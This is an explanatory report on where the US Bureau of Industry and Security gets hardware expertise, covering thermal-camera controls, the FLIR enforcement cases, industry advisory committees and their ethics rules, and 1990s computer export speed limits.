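# Where export-control agencies get their hardware expertise: company advisers, government laboratories, independent researchers and their own engineers

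## What an export-control agency needs to know about hardware

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes and enforces export controls on dual-use items, which are goods, software and technologies with both civilian and military uses. Advanced computer chips and the machines that make them now get most of the attention, but BIS also controls lasers, machine tools, aircraft parts, some toxins and certain firearms. Its main legal authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which it implements through the Export Administration Regulations. Timura and Toussaint (2026), two lawyers who advise exporters, note in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* that these regulations usually still apply to an item wherever it goes, so BIS can restrict a sale between two foreign companies that takes place entirely outside the United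 States.

Two BIS units do most of the export work. Export Administration writes the rules and decides on licences. Export Enforcement investigates violations, and its special agents can make arrests, serve subpoenas and seize goods leaving the country. BIS as a whole had 585 funded positions in fiscal 2024, according to *Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office.

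Many export-control rules describe products by their physical properties, so an official who writes or applies one has to understand how the product works. BIS makes none of the products it regulates, and the people who understand them best often want to sell them.

### From the list to a licence

The Commerce Control List is the agency's catalogue of items that may need an export licence. BIS divides it into ten categories (including electronics, computers, and lasers and sensors) and splits each category into the same five groups: equipment, test and production gear, materials, software, and technology. Every entry has a five-character code, the Export Control Classification Number.

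Thermal cameras are a good example because people buy them for ordinary reasons. They turn very small differences in temperature into a picture, so they work in complete darkness and through smoke. The Department of Energy's *HRP Job Aid Cameras*, an undated guide to spotting sensitive equipment, includes a $1,499 hand-held model that can pick out an animal up to 3,740 feet away. Its export-control code begins with 6A003. The 6 stands for lasers and sensors, the A for equipment, and the first 0 for national security, the main reason for the control. The 3 is a serial number.

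Each entry has four parts: a heading that describes the item, the licence requirements with the reasons for them, the exceptions, and a list of exactly which items the entry covers. That list contains most of the technical parameters, which are measurable properties, such as computing speed, whose values decide whether the control applies. For the common kind of thermal camera, which needs no cooling system, an important parameter is the frame rate. A camera that takes more than 9 pictures a second (9 hertz, or Hz) falls under 6A003, while one that runs at 9 Hz or below falls under 6A993, which has much lighter controls. The Department of Energy notes that many manufacturers sell the same model in a fast and a slow version. This gives some idea of how closely companies design their products around the list.

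An exporter starts by finding the item's code. It then checks the reasons for control against a chart of countries, looks for an exception, and applies to BIS for a licence if it finds none. Items that come under the regulations but fit no entry are labelled EAR99 and usually need no licence. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each review the application and make a recommendation, and the Operating Committee takes up disagreements. BIS's *Procedures for processing license applications* give the government 90 days to settle a case or send it to the President. In fiscal 2023 BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. That is roughly 150 applications every working day, so reviewers can't learn much about most of them.

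### Four tasks

An agency first has to choose which technical parameter to control and where to set the limit. When BIS revised its thermal camera rules in the Federal Register (2009), it sorted cameras by frame rate and by the number of heat-sensitive elements in the sensor, which work like the pixels in an ordinary camera. More elements record more detail, and a higher frame rate follows a moving object better. BIS set the limits at 60 Hz and 111,000 elements, so a 320-by-240 sensor (76,800 elements) was within the element limit and a 640-by-512 sensor (327,680) was over it. Cameras within both limits could go to 36 friendly countries without a licence, unless the exporter was sending them to be built into another civil product. BIS has since amended the details, but its reasoning is still a good guide to what an official has to find out: which property tracks military usefulness, where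 civilian needs stop, and whether foreign suppliers already sell the same thing, in which case a tight limit mostly takes sales away from American companies.

An agency also needs to know whether the buyer can change the controlled property after the sale. In 2009, BIS created a new entry for software that could raise a camera's frame rate above 9 Hz, since a customer could otherwise buy the slow version and speed it up. An official who knew only the specification sheet would have missed this. Some of the other facts are commercial, and BIS has to ask for them. For its *2012 Night Vision Assessment* (2012), it drew up a survey to learn what night-vision components and equipment were on the market, including those for military use only.

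The second task is classification, which means deciding where on the list a product belongs. Companies do most of this themselves. BIS's *Classify your item* tells an exporter to ask the manufacturer for the code, work it out from the list, or request an official answer, which BIS promises within 14 days. The official who answers needs to know what the product does as built, and the agency can make serious mistakes about this.

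BIS's *Settlement Agreement* (2021) with FLIR Systems, an Oregon maker of thermal cameras, describes one such case. In 2013 FLIR wanted the government to rule that a new sensor was a commercial item under BIS's jurisdiction. Until then the government had generally treated such sensors as military equipment, under the State Department's separate rules for defence articles. From the first meetings, officials worried that someone could move the sensor from a camera to a weapon sight. FLIR replied that it had developed an encrypted "handshake" so that the sensor would run only with FLIR's electronics. The Defense Department asked for more detail and got a white paper. BIS asked FLIR to verify the claim, and a senior compliance representative did. FLIR got the ruling in December 2013.

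FLIR had never made the handshake work. It had also described the sensor as designed for smartphones while planning other uses, and its first sale of cameras with the sensor went to a defence customer for use in tiny drones. The government learned of the false statements several years later, when FLIR disclosed them itself. The company admitted the allegations and paid $307,922. The government reviewed the classification in 2018 and upheld it, so the false statements may not have led to a wrong classification, but officials in 2013 had relied on a safeguard that did not exist. The settlement describes a year of questions and written replies. Testing a working sample in a laboratory might have settled the matter much sooner.

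Judging a licence application takes a different kind of knowledge. By then the official usually knows what the item is. For a camera, the official has to find out what the buyer could do with it that the buyer cannot do now, and how easily it could pass to someone else. BIS also weighs the item's end use, the reliability of each party and any available intelligence. The customer can matter more than the camera's frame rate. Under the current federal rules in the eCFR, even a camera at or below 9 Hz can need a licence if the exporter knows that a military user will get it.

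The official can also approve a sale with conditions, and then has to work out which conditions would catch misuse. In May 2020 BIS licensed a single $1,000 camera for demonstrations by FLIR's Shanghai company, on condition that the company record the date, audience, location and serial number each time. The condition was sensible, but it depended on the licence holder to keep the records. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Teledyne FLIR LLC*, from February 2026 (Teledyne had bought FLIR in 2021), the Shanghai company did not keep them.

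The same order illustrates the last task, investigating a violation. It covers 19 violations and a $1 million penalty. Ten of the violations depended on how FLIR calculated the American share of a camera's value, because a foreign-made product comes under US rules if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value. FLIR sent camera kits to Sweden, where they went into cameras for China, and it counted only the value of the sensor in each kit. BIS held that it should have counted the whole kit. In an invented example, the finished camera sells for $1,000, the kit is worth $300 and the sensor $200. Counting only the sensor gives 20 percent, so no licence is needed, but counting the whole kit gives 30 percent, so the camera needs one.

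To make that case, an investigator had to know whether a sensor, a circuit board and some brackets in a blister pack amount to a camera. Under the list, they do if the electronics can output a signal once connected to power. An investigator also has to know what hardware should cost. FLIR and a Chinese drone maker had agreed on a "market collaboration fee" partly to raise the price of a joint product and so push the American share below 25 percent. In the invented example, a product price of $1,300 reduces the kit's share to 23 percent. FLIR's undervaluation went back to at least 2013, and as with the handshake, the company reported it, after an internal review in 2018.

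Chips raise the same questions with more at stake, and the newest rules also cover how they are used. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from November, restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent out large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in certain countries, including China. It makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks what an online shopper sees next. The same chips can train an AI model, so someone has to determine what a data centre abroad is using them for, probably from the owner's description.

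### Knowing the answer and having a stake in it

BIS can get this knowledge from five sources. Technical advisory committees, made up largely of company employees, have advised it on parameters and procedures since the 1970s. Individual companies brief officials about their own products, as FLIR did. The Departments of Defense and Energy have their own engineers and can call on government laboratories. The contacts in the Energy Department's camera guide all work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Independent analysts at universities and think tanks study the technology but don't work for the companies that the controls regulate. BIS also employs some engineers and analysts in Export Administration, and in its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* it sought 19 more positions there for specialised engineers and related work.

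The obvious worry about the first two, that companies will mislead the agency, mixes up three things: an information advantage, a conflict of interest and regulatory capture. An information advantage is what a regulated company knows about its products, customers and plans that the agency cannot readily find out. FLIR had a large one, because it knew that it had no working handshake and the officials did not. A conflict of interest is a stake in the answer, which FLIR also had because it wanted to sell the sensor commercially. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the interests of the companies it regulates. Nothing in the settlement points to capture. Officials raised the right concern at the start and kept asking about it for a year, FLIR gave them a false answer, and BIS later penalised the company.

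These problems need different remedies. Testing a sample, or making companies report more, reduces an information advantage. A second opinion from someone with a different stake helps with a conflict of interest. Neither does much about capture, since a captured agency can have excellent information and decline to act on it. Countering capture takes outside pressure, for example from Congress or other departments. But the problems also make each other worse. Timura and Toussaint tell exporters that the recent loss of institutional memory at BIS could allow new approaches to export controls. This is ordinary, legal lobbying, but officials who cannot judge a technical argument will probably rely on whoever brings them one, and companies can afford to bring many.

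A source with a stake in the answer can still be useful. FLIR's engineers were partial, but they knew the sensor thoroughly. A university physicist in 2013 would have had no reason to shade the truth but could not have known whether the handshake worked, though he or she might have been able to explain how people usually defeat such locks. Sources outside industry also have stakes. A think tank has funders, a department responsible for military security may prefer to refuse licenses, and BIS itself reports heavy caseloads in its budget requests to Congress.

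So it makes sense to put the same four questions to every source:

1. What can it see? A manufacturer sees the design, the test results and the order book. An outside analyst may have only public documents and a product bought in a shop.
2. What does it gain from the answer? The gain need not come from a looser rule. A company may be glad of a strict limit that catches only its competitor.
3. Can others check its advice? The only figure Transport Topics gives for waiting times in 2025, an average of 76 days for chip licences to allies in the first half of the year, came from an industry association that had collected it from its members. They had an interest in showing delay, and BIS had not yet published its own report for the year.
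4. How fast can it respond? A laboratory study that takes six months is fine for a new rule. It is no help to an official with 14 days to classify a sensor.

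## Since the 1970s: advisory committees of exporters

American exporters got a formal say in export controls in 1972. The United States was then stricter than its allies, which coordinated their controls on trade with communist countries through CoCom, so an American company could lose a sale that a West German one was free to make. That August, *Public Law 92-412* (1972) required the Secretary of Commerce to investigate which controls the country could drop, with priority for goods that had large potential export markets. The President had to lift any control that only the United States applied if foreign suppliers sold comparable goods freely and in significant quantities, unless he had adequate evidence that lifting it would harm national security.

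Congress turned to exporters to find out what foreign suppliers were selling and how good it was. If representatives of a substantial part of an industry asked in writing, the Secretary of Commerce had to appoint a technical advisory committee for any group of products he found hard to evaluate. Each committee would include members from industry and government and elect its own chairman, and industry members could serve no more than two years in a row. The Commerce Department chartered several committees in 1973, including one for machine tools, one for materials, and one for computers, electronics and telecommunications, according to the later charters that appear with BIS's *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Private-Sector Members*.

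The CIA noticed the conflict of interest within three weeks. In a memo on the new law, *Amendments to the Export Administration Act* (1972), its director of economic research, Maurice Ernst, wrote that he thought Congress had designed the law more to encourage exports than to control them, and that the industry experts had "a vested interest in relaxing US controls." He also expected agencies to come under pressure to find cogent reasons for the controls they wanted to keep. This pressure may have mattered as much as the technical advice, since officials could no longer simply leave an item on the list and had to defend controlling it, often against people who knew the product better.

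### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) the same year, partly to prevent this kind of problem. GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004), an audit of how agencies choose their outside advisers, says Congress acted because committees were multiplying without much oversight and special interests had too much influence over officials.

Under FACA, each committee needs a charter, which generally lapses after two years unless the agency or Congress renews it. A federal official must call or approve the meetings and attend them. The agency must announce meetings in advance, open most of them to the public and make minutes available. Members must be "fairly balanced" in their points of view, and neither the agency nor any special interest may inappropriately influence their advice.

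FACA's rules apply only to groups. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* quotes the legal definition, which covers any committee, panel, task force or similar body that an agency sets up or uses to get advice. A company that briefs officials about its own product is not a group in this sense, so it can generally do so without a charter, a public notice or minutes. FLIR's 2013 talks with the government about its sensor were of this kind. The 1972 export law also left the Secretary free to consult anyone at any time.

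Courts have weakened the requirement of balance by giving agencies broad discretion over what counts as balanced. In *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security seeks members with diverse views "on the concerns of the exporting community," balanced where possible between large and small firms. Large and small exporters have different problems, but both want to export. Under that description, only the academic or government members might speak for people who think a control is too loose.

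Long and Beierle view FACA more favorably, crediting it with limiting the unbalanced influence that special interests had through advisory committees. But their paper is about environmental decisions, where an agency can seat an environmental group opposite a chemical company. Export-control agencies have fewer natural opponents of exporters to invite. For example, a tight limit on thermal cameras benefits soldiers who might otherwise face enemies equipped with them, but those soldiers have no trade association to represent them.

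### The Bucy report

Executives also influenced export controls through the Defense Department. In the mid-1970s a task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the department, studied the export of American technology. J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, chaired the task force, and its report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), is usually called the Bucy report.

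Six of the 15 people on the task force, counting its secretary, came from companies and nine from government. Company people made up a much larger share of the four subcommittees, which covered airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips, and a company executive chaired each one. The chip subcommittee included Gordon Moore of Intel and people from Texas Instruments, Motorola, Fairchild and TRW. It also had two members from Sandia, which ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, and two from the Defense Department.

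All four subcommittees concluded that knowledge of how to design and manufacture a product was the most important thing to protect. The task force ranked 17 ways in which such knowledge moves between countries. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, came at the top, along with joint ventures and licences that included extensive teaching. Ordinary product sales came near the bottom, with sales literature and trade exhibits. The task force wanted to tightly control the methods at the top and decontrol those at the bottom, because it reasoned that a buyer who takes a product apart rarely learns how to make it.

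It recommended that controls concentrate on three kinds of export:

- detailed design and manufacturing instructions
- "keystone" equipment, meaning the one special machine that completes a production line when anyone can buy the rest
- products that come with sophisticated instructions for operating, applying or maintaining them

Finished products would stay under control only if they had direct military significance, and officials would judge them more by what they could do than by how the buyer promised to use them. The task force had little faith in such promises and thought the government should not rely on them at all when it needed a high degree of certainty.

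The board approved the report, and its chairman urged the Defense Department to put it into practice. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the department to draw up a list of militarily critical technologies. The act gave primary emphasis to the same three kinds of export as the report, in nearly the same words.

The advice suited companies that sold finished products, because they could ship more of them while the government helped to stop foreign competitors from learning how the products were made. The report opens with a passage, attributed to Lenin, about capitalism planting the seeds of its own destruction by building up foreign competitors. But the advice was not purely self-serving, because companies also earned money from licences and factory deals, which were to get the strictest treatment. The instrument makers' own subcommittee agreed that inspection and test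 equipment could be critical. The idea of a keystone machine survives in today's controls on chipmaking tools, which rest on much the same reasoning, that a country can buy most of a production line and still be unable to run it.

The task force's weaker claim was that people "currently involved in the practice" of a technology, from both industry and government, should decide how far ahead the United States was, with help from the intelligence agencies. This is a reasonable way to find people who know the answer, but it also gives a company a say in whether its own lead is large enough to need protecting. The task force did not suggest a way to deal with this.

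### How the chip and computer committee works

BIS had seven technical advisory committees in 2009 and six in 2023. Four of the six cover categories of the Commerce Control List. The fifth covers regulations and procedures, and the sixth covers emerging technologies five to ten years ahead.

The Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee covers chips, computers, telecommunications and information security. Under the *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee Charter*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) renewed in mid-2025, the committee advises on technical specifications, the availability of similar products abroad, changes to the control list (including those the United States negotiates with other countries) and new regulations. It also helped with the formula BIS used to measure the speed of exported computers.

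Applicants answer a recruitment notice, such as the one from 2023, with a résumé and an affirmation of US citizenship. Registered foreign agents and representatives of companies controlled by a foreign government can't join. Members must be able to qualify for a Secret clearance because some advice depends on classified information. The Secretary of Commerce can appoint up to 60 members and remove any of them at will. A term lasts four years, and industry members can't serve more than four consecutive years, twice the limit Congress set in 1972. Members who miss four meetings in a row lose their seats.

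The members elect a chairperson, though the Secretary or the head of BIS may suggest candidates. Meetings are normally held quarterly and last a day or two. The chairperson calls them, but the designated federal officer, a BIS employee, must approve each meeting and its agenda. The officer attends the whole meeting and can end it in the public interest. Under FACA, sessions are open by default, but members can discuss classified material in closed ones. The use of closed sessions came under debate in 2025 and 2026.

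Between meetings, members draft recommendations and comment on each other's drafts. A subcommittee may do the detailed work, but it has to report to the full committee and can't advise BIS directly. Finished advice goes to the Assistant Secretary for Export Administration and then to the Under Secretary who heads BIS. The charter doesn't require either official to follow it.

The agency also has more control over what it asks the committee than Congress originally gave it. In 1972 an industry could demand a committee, and Commerce then had to consult it on matters within its expertise. Under the 2025 charter, BIS consults the committee where the department has a "recognized need." The committee may therefore find it hard to get a subject onto the agenda if the agency doesn't want to discuss it, which would limit its ability both to criticize the agency and to lobby it.

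BIS puts the annual cost at $53,182, including 0.3 of a staff year. It does not pay members or cover their travel. If all 60 seats were full and everyone came, four meetings of one or two days would supply 240 to 480 days of expert time a year, not counting any drafting. That is cheap, but 0.3 of a staff year is only about 16 weeks of one person's work, and notices, clearances and scheduling probably take much of it, so other BIS staff would have to do most of the checking.

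The lack of pay also affects who can serve. A large chipmaker can treat an engineer's four trips to Washington as a business expense. A professor or the founder of a ten-person company has to find the money elsewhere and benefits less from serving. BIS can use its notices to ask for a balance between large and small firms, but its terms favour people whose employers have enough at stake to cover the expense.

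It is hard for the public to find out which companies the committee's industry members now come from. An older charter described them as engineers, scientists and other qualified people from a cross-section of the computer, electronics and telecommunications industries. In August 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's page *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* had only the words "Coming soon" under the heading for members. The charter opens committee records to public inspection, subject to the Freedom of Information Act, but an outsider reading a recommendation also needs to know whose employees wrote it. The Bucy report, by comparison, printed the name and employer of every industry member, even though it dealt with Cold War military technology.

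### Representatives and the ethics rules

Every member of the Information Systems committee who does not work for the federal government sits as a representative, a status that determines which conflict-of-interest rules apply.

An agency that wants outside advice can appoint someone as a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 to make it easier to hire experts for occasional work. Special government employees serve no more than 130 days a year and give the government their own best judgement. The main criminal statute on financial conflicts, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, bars them from taking part in a "particular matter" that may directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse, minor child or business partner. They must also file a confidential report each year on their sources of income and assets.

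A representative speaks for an interest, such as a company, an industry or a union. The Office of Government Ethics explains in *Advisory Committee Members* that a representative is not a government employee, so the criminal statute and the requirement to file a financial report do not apply. According to GAO, the agency expects a representative to bring "a particular and known bias."

Suppose the committee is discussing a speed limit that covers the chips of only three companies, and an engineer at one of them owns a large block of its shares. If the engineer were a special government employee, the job alone might not be a problem, because interests from outside employment are exempt when a matter affects a whole class of employers alike. The exemption does not cover shares, however, so the engineer would probably have to stay out of the discussion unless the agency granted a waiver. As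 a representative, the same engineer can join the discussion and draft the recommendation without reporting the shares to anyone.

In 2004 GAO criticized some agencies for appointing people as representatives when they wanted independent advice from them. It does not object to representatives in general. It looked closely at nine departments and agencies, not including Commerce, and found that Agriculture, Energy and the Interior appointed most or all of their advisers as representatives. Some of these advisers were meant to represent a field of expertise. GAO thought this made no sense, because a field such as chemistry has no position to represent, and the Office of Government Ethics agreed. Across the government, only about 35 percent of committee members were special government employees.

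In guidance issued that July, the ethics office acknowledged that some agencies might be using the "representative" label mainly to spare their advisers the financial forms, and called this improper. In a follow-up memo, the Office of Government Ethics (2005) reported that some agencies had since reclassified members from representatives to special government employees.

Under GAO's test, BIS is probably right to treat an Intel employee as a representative, because the other committee members know the company has an interest. The case is weaker for the academics whom BIS also recruits. If BIS appoints a professor because she understands chip design, it is unclear which interest she represents, and the special category seems to fit her better. But the charter gives every non-federal member the same status.

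The Intel employee's label discloses the employer's interest, but a personal interest, such as a patent or an investment in a start-up, can stay hidden. GAO recommended that agencies at least give representatives ethics training and ask whether anyone might reasonably question their participation. GAO marks this recommendation as "Not Implemented" on its tracking page. The ethics office replied that it had no authority over people who were not government employees, and the General Services Administration, which oversees advisory committees, deferred to that office on ethics. The 2025 charter requires appropriate training for members but does not mention asking about their investments.

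A bill to tighten the rules passed the House in 2008 but not the Senate. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Twisted Advice* supported a bill of this kind, after finding that people with industry ties dominated many advisory committees whose members served as representatives. The centre is an advocacy group that had campaigned on the issue, but the finding is unsurprising for BIS's committees, which Congress originally set up to hear from industry.

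### Whether members gain from a seat

A conflict of interest gives members a reason to slant their advice, but it does not prove that their advice changes policy. Feinstein and Hemel (2020) note in *Outside Advisers Inside Agencies* that more than 75,000 outsiders sit on over a thousand federal committees, yet there is little evidence on whether these committees are balanced or how they influence decisions. The closest statistical studies come from medicine and banking.

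Chan and Dickstein (2019), in *Industry Input in Policy Making*, studied how Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, sets the prices it pays doctors. A committee of physicians evaluates proposals from medical specialties and makes recommendations. For each proposal, Chan and Dickstein measured the proposing specialty's affiliation with the committee by how similar its services were to those of the specialties that held seats. A one-standard-deviation increase in affiliation, roughly the difference between an ordinary proposal and a fairly well-connected one, raised prices by 10 percent. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that removing this effect would shift about $1.9 billion a year between services.

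That is a large effect, and the setting resembles export control in that a committee can slightly change a number, whether a price or a technical parameter, without making an obviously absurd recommendation. The $1.9 billion also moves from some doctors to others. A biased chip committee could likewise choose a limit that helped one company at the expense of another without loosening the controls overall.

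Chan and Dickstein also found that proposals from better-connected specialties came with lower-quality surveys, perhaps because people who expect a friendly hearing collect less evidence. But they do not conclude that Medicare should abolish the committee. According to NYU Stern's *Michael Dickstein and David Chan's paper on Medicare*, they also compared Medicare's prices with those of private insurers and found signs that even a biased committee may improve the information behind the prices.

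A medical committee is still a poor stand-in for BIS's advisory committees. It belongs to a private association and uses surveys of doctors' work. Researchers also could not easily repeat the comparison for a chip committee, because there is no equivalent set of private prices to check its numbers against.

The banking study is closer to the legal setting but much less complete. *Federal Advisory Committees and Regulatory Flexibility*, a conference paper, looks at a federal advisory group for small banks. It uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in profits at banks that gained or lost a seat with the change at other banks over the same period. The agency had fixed the timing of membership changes when it formed the group, which removes one of the obvious objections to this kind of comparison, that a bank could choose to join just as its business was picking up.

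Profits rose significantly at the members' banks. They also rose at banks with similar loan portfolios, which the author takes as a sign that the group may have given regulators good advice as well as capturing them. The inference about good advice seems too generous, because similar banks would also have gained if the members had simply won easier rules for banks like their own. The results are preliminary, and the abstract doesn't give the size of the effect.

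Evidence about political access in general is a little stronger. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Brown and Huang report that companies' shares did about 0.9 percent better than expected after their executives met officials at the White House. They also found that these companies later won more government contracts than similar companies that had no such meetings. But the 0.9 percent figure is probably a poor guide to the value of an engineer's seat on a BIS committee. Executives go to the White House to discuss whatever matters most to their company, whereas the engineer spends a day or two discussing chip specifications under an agenda that BIS has approved.

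None of these studies covers export controls, but they make it reasonable to expect some bias in the committees' recommendations, and the Medicare result suggests that the bias could be large enough to matter. They can't show how often BIS acts on biased advice. Finding that out would require comparing the committee's recommendations with its membership and with the limits that BIS later adopted, which is harder because the member list is blank.

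### What exporters know

Defenders of the committees usually argue that nobody else has the information, and their argument is strongest for production. The Bucy task force found that the details of making chips and jet engines were "hard earned and hard learned," and companies held much of this knowledge as group experience. A manufacturer knows which machine is holding up a production line and which specification its engineers could change in a week. An official would not learn either from a chip's published figures.

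Exporters also know a lot about foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get something similar from another country. Their sales staff find out when they lose an order to a French or Japanese rival. The National Academies pointed out in a study of export controls that the government has less reason to notice such losses, because it does not directly bear the controls' costs to industry.

The word "alone" is too strong, because intelligence agencies and government laboratories know things about foreign technology that companies do not. The Bucy task force itself wanted their help. Exporters also have an obvious incentive to conclude that foreign equivalents exist. The 1972 law required foreign goods to be "comparable in quality," which leaves plenty of room for argument about a machine that is almost as accurate or a chip that fails more often.

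Still, BIS can check a claim about a foreign product more easily than most other claims. It can ask for the model number, look for the price and sometimes buy one. A claim about a company's own factory is much harder to test. Here a committee has an advantage over a private briefing because it includes other engineers from the same industry, some of them from competitors, who may recognise an exaggeration that an official would miss. If FLIR had been required to describe its "handshake" to a rival's sensor engineers in 2013, one of them might have asked how it worked.

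FLIR would probably have refused, because companies do not like to explain unfinished products to their competitors, and a security clearance does not protect a trade secret from a competitor on the same committee. So a committee is better at questions where the whole industry knows roughly the same thing, such as how fast ordinary computers will be in two years, than at questions about what one company has built. Its members can also agree unanimously because they share a commercial interest. Rival exporters will correct each other's engineering, but if all of them would sell more under a looser limit, none has much reason to argue for a tight one.

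## 1990 to 2006: setting speed limits for exported computers

In the 1990s American computer makers wanted to export faster machines than the rules allowed, so the government paid university researchers for a second opinion on how fast an exported computer could be before it threatened national security. Congress's auditors at GAO later reviewed the researchers' evidence and asked the government departments for theirs. This is one of the best-documented disputes over export controls, so much of the advice can be compared with what happened afterwards.

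### One number for every computer

Governments use supercomputers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and track submarines. In 1984 the United States and Japan, whose companies made the fastest ones, agreed to control exports of them jointly. Officials began with a list of the ten or so fastest machines, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The two governments did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to see licensing decisions as arbitrary.

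In June 1990 CoCom, the allied export-control body, adopted a measure called composite theoretical performance (CTP). It rates any computer, from a desktop PC to a supercomputer, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). Exporters calculate it from the hardware alone, using how quickly each processor carries out different kinds of operation, how many bits it handles at a time, and how the processors connect. CoCom's members did not want to rely on timed test programs, because the results also depend on software.

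When a machine has many processors, CTP counts the fastest in full and discounts the rest, since processors lose time passing data to one another. BIS reprinted the discounts in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that replaced CTP as the limit for computers. If the processors have separate memories and fast links, the 2nd to the 32nd count for 75 percent each, the 33rd to the 64th for 60 percent, and later ones for less. An invented machine with 64 identical processors of 100 Mtops would rate

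100 × (1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60) = 4,345 Mtops,

or about two-thirds of the 6,400 that simple addition gives.

The United States and Japan set their first CTP limit for supercomputers in 1991, at 195 Mtops. Workstations, the powerful desktop machines that engineers use, soon exceeded it. When President Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee challenged him to raise the limit because her company was building workstations above it. His administration proposed 2,000 Mtops but agreed with Japan on 1,500, which took effect in February 1994. By 1998, according to GAO, a PC with Intel's 350 MHz Pentium II chip rated 408 Mtops, about twice the 1991 limit.

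The speed limits kept going out of date because supercomputers and office machines had begun to use the same chips. A new microprocessor took billions of dollars to develop, and only PCs and workstations sold in large enough numbers to recover that cost. Companies that built large parallel machines, which split a problem among many processors, therefore bought chips designed for workstations. Even Cray, the best-known supercomputer maker, did this for its T3D.

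Customers could also speed a machine up after they bought it. In 1994 a two-processor Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge cost $128,000 and the full 18-processor version cost $1.2 million. The owner could upgrade from one to the other by switching the machine off, adding processor boards and restarting it. A customer with less money could link ordinary workstations into a cluster using free software from the internet. There was no approved method for calculating a cluster's CTP.

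An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete in 1991, the year the two governments agreed on 195 Mtops.

### A floor and a ceiling

In early 1995 an interagency group led by the National Security Council ordered a study in time for new talks with Japan. Seymour Goodman, a professor at the University of Arizona and a fellow at Stanford, carried it out with Peter Wolcott, who taught at the University of Nebraska, and Grey Burkhart, who ran a consulting engineering firm. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the study, and Commerce paid for it under contract, with some support from the Carnegie Corporation and the universities. The researchers were independent of the computer makers, but Commerce, their client, had been asking for a higher limit since 1993.

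They began with three conditions for controlling fast computers. Some important military or intelligence problems must require such computers, some hostile or worrying country must be able to work on those problems, and the computers must have features that make them practical to control. The control has no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and it doesn't work if the third fails.

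From these conditions they derived a range for the limit. The floor was the speed of the fastest computer that governments could no longer keep from a determined buyer. The ceiling came from the least demanding military use that needed a machine faster than the floor. Governments could not enforce a limit below the floor, and a limit above the ceiling would allow sales of computers for a military use that governments could still have prevented.

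They set the floor by judging how hard each machine was to track, considering its size, age and price, how many the maker had sold, whether dealers handled it, and how easily the owner could add processors. They assumed that a machine becomes uncontrollable about two years after it first ships, when a second-hand market develops. In mid-1995 the fastest machines they judged uncontrollable were the Silicon Graphics Challenge series and the Cray CS6400, which put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops. They expected it to rise to about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Computers built in Russia, China and India did not affect the figure because they were slower than the Western machines.

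The ceiling was harder to determine. The researchers reviewed about 700 Defense Department projects, mostly through the databases of a Pentagon office that bought supercomputers, and interviewed the engineers on a small fraction of them. They asked each engineer for the least computing power that would do the job, which was an unfamiliar question because engineers usually think about the faster computer they want next. They then looked up the CTP of the smallest machine each engineer named. It could be well below the CTP of the machine the project actually used, as it was for the design of the F-22 fighter.

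Their results weakened the usual case for the controls. A country could already design a first-generation nuclear weapon on computers whose export nobody could control, and code-breakers could use clusters of workstations. The uses that still needed faster computers fell into two groups. One started at about 7,000 Mtops and included work on acoustic sensors and some kinds of radar imaging. The other started at about 10,000 Mtops and included military weather forecasting and processing images aboard drones.

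Goodman and colleagues did not recommend a single limit. They said that officials should choose one near the floor or near the ceiling, depending on how cautious they wanted to be:

- A limit of 4,200 to 5,000 Mtops would control everything that could be controlled, but it would rapidly become obsolete in 1996 and 1997.
- A limit of 5,000 to 7,000 would last through 1996 and give up very few additional military uses.
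- They saw little reason to go from 7,000 to 10,000, because several important uses would slip under the limit.
- A limit of 10,000 to 15,000 would give up still more, for no good reason in the near future.

They also wanted the government to repeat the exercise at least once a year, since it had tended to put off reviews until industry complained enough. They had about three months for the study and warned that errors probably remained.

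### What the manufacturers supplied

The floor depended heavily on information from companies. The researchers thanked people at 14 firms, including Cray, IBM, Intel, Silicon Graphics and Sun, for information or comments on drafts. Only the manufacturers knew how many machines they had sold, through which dealers, and what they planned to ship next. They could all expect to sell more under a higher limit, so they had a reason to describe their products as impossible to track.

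Cray and Silicon Graphics said they were confident that they still knew where nearly every one of their machines was. The researchers classed the machines as uncontrollable anyway, because an owner could add processors without telling anyone. This was reasonable, but it was the researchers' own judgement rather than something the companies had reported. They also asked companies how many machines a maker could sell before it lost track of them. The answers ranged from about 200 to several thousand, which is wide enough to support almost any floor for the speed limit.

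The researchers disagreed with industry most clearly about clusters. In January 1995 the Computer Systems Technical Advisory Committee, then the industry committee for computers, had sent in a recommendation on high-performance machines, with a calculation that assumed workstations in a cluster work at 75 percent efficiency. On that assumption, a hypothetical cluster of 50 workstations rated at 200 Mtops each would amount to a 7,500-Mtops computer, and almost any limit would look pointless.

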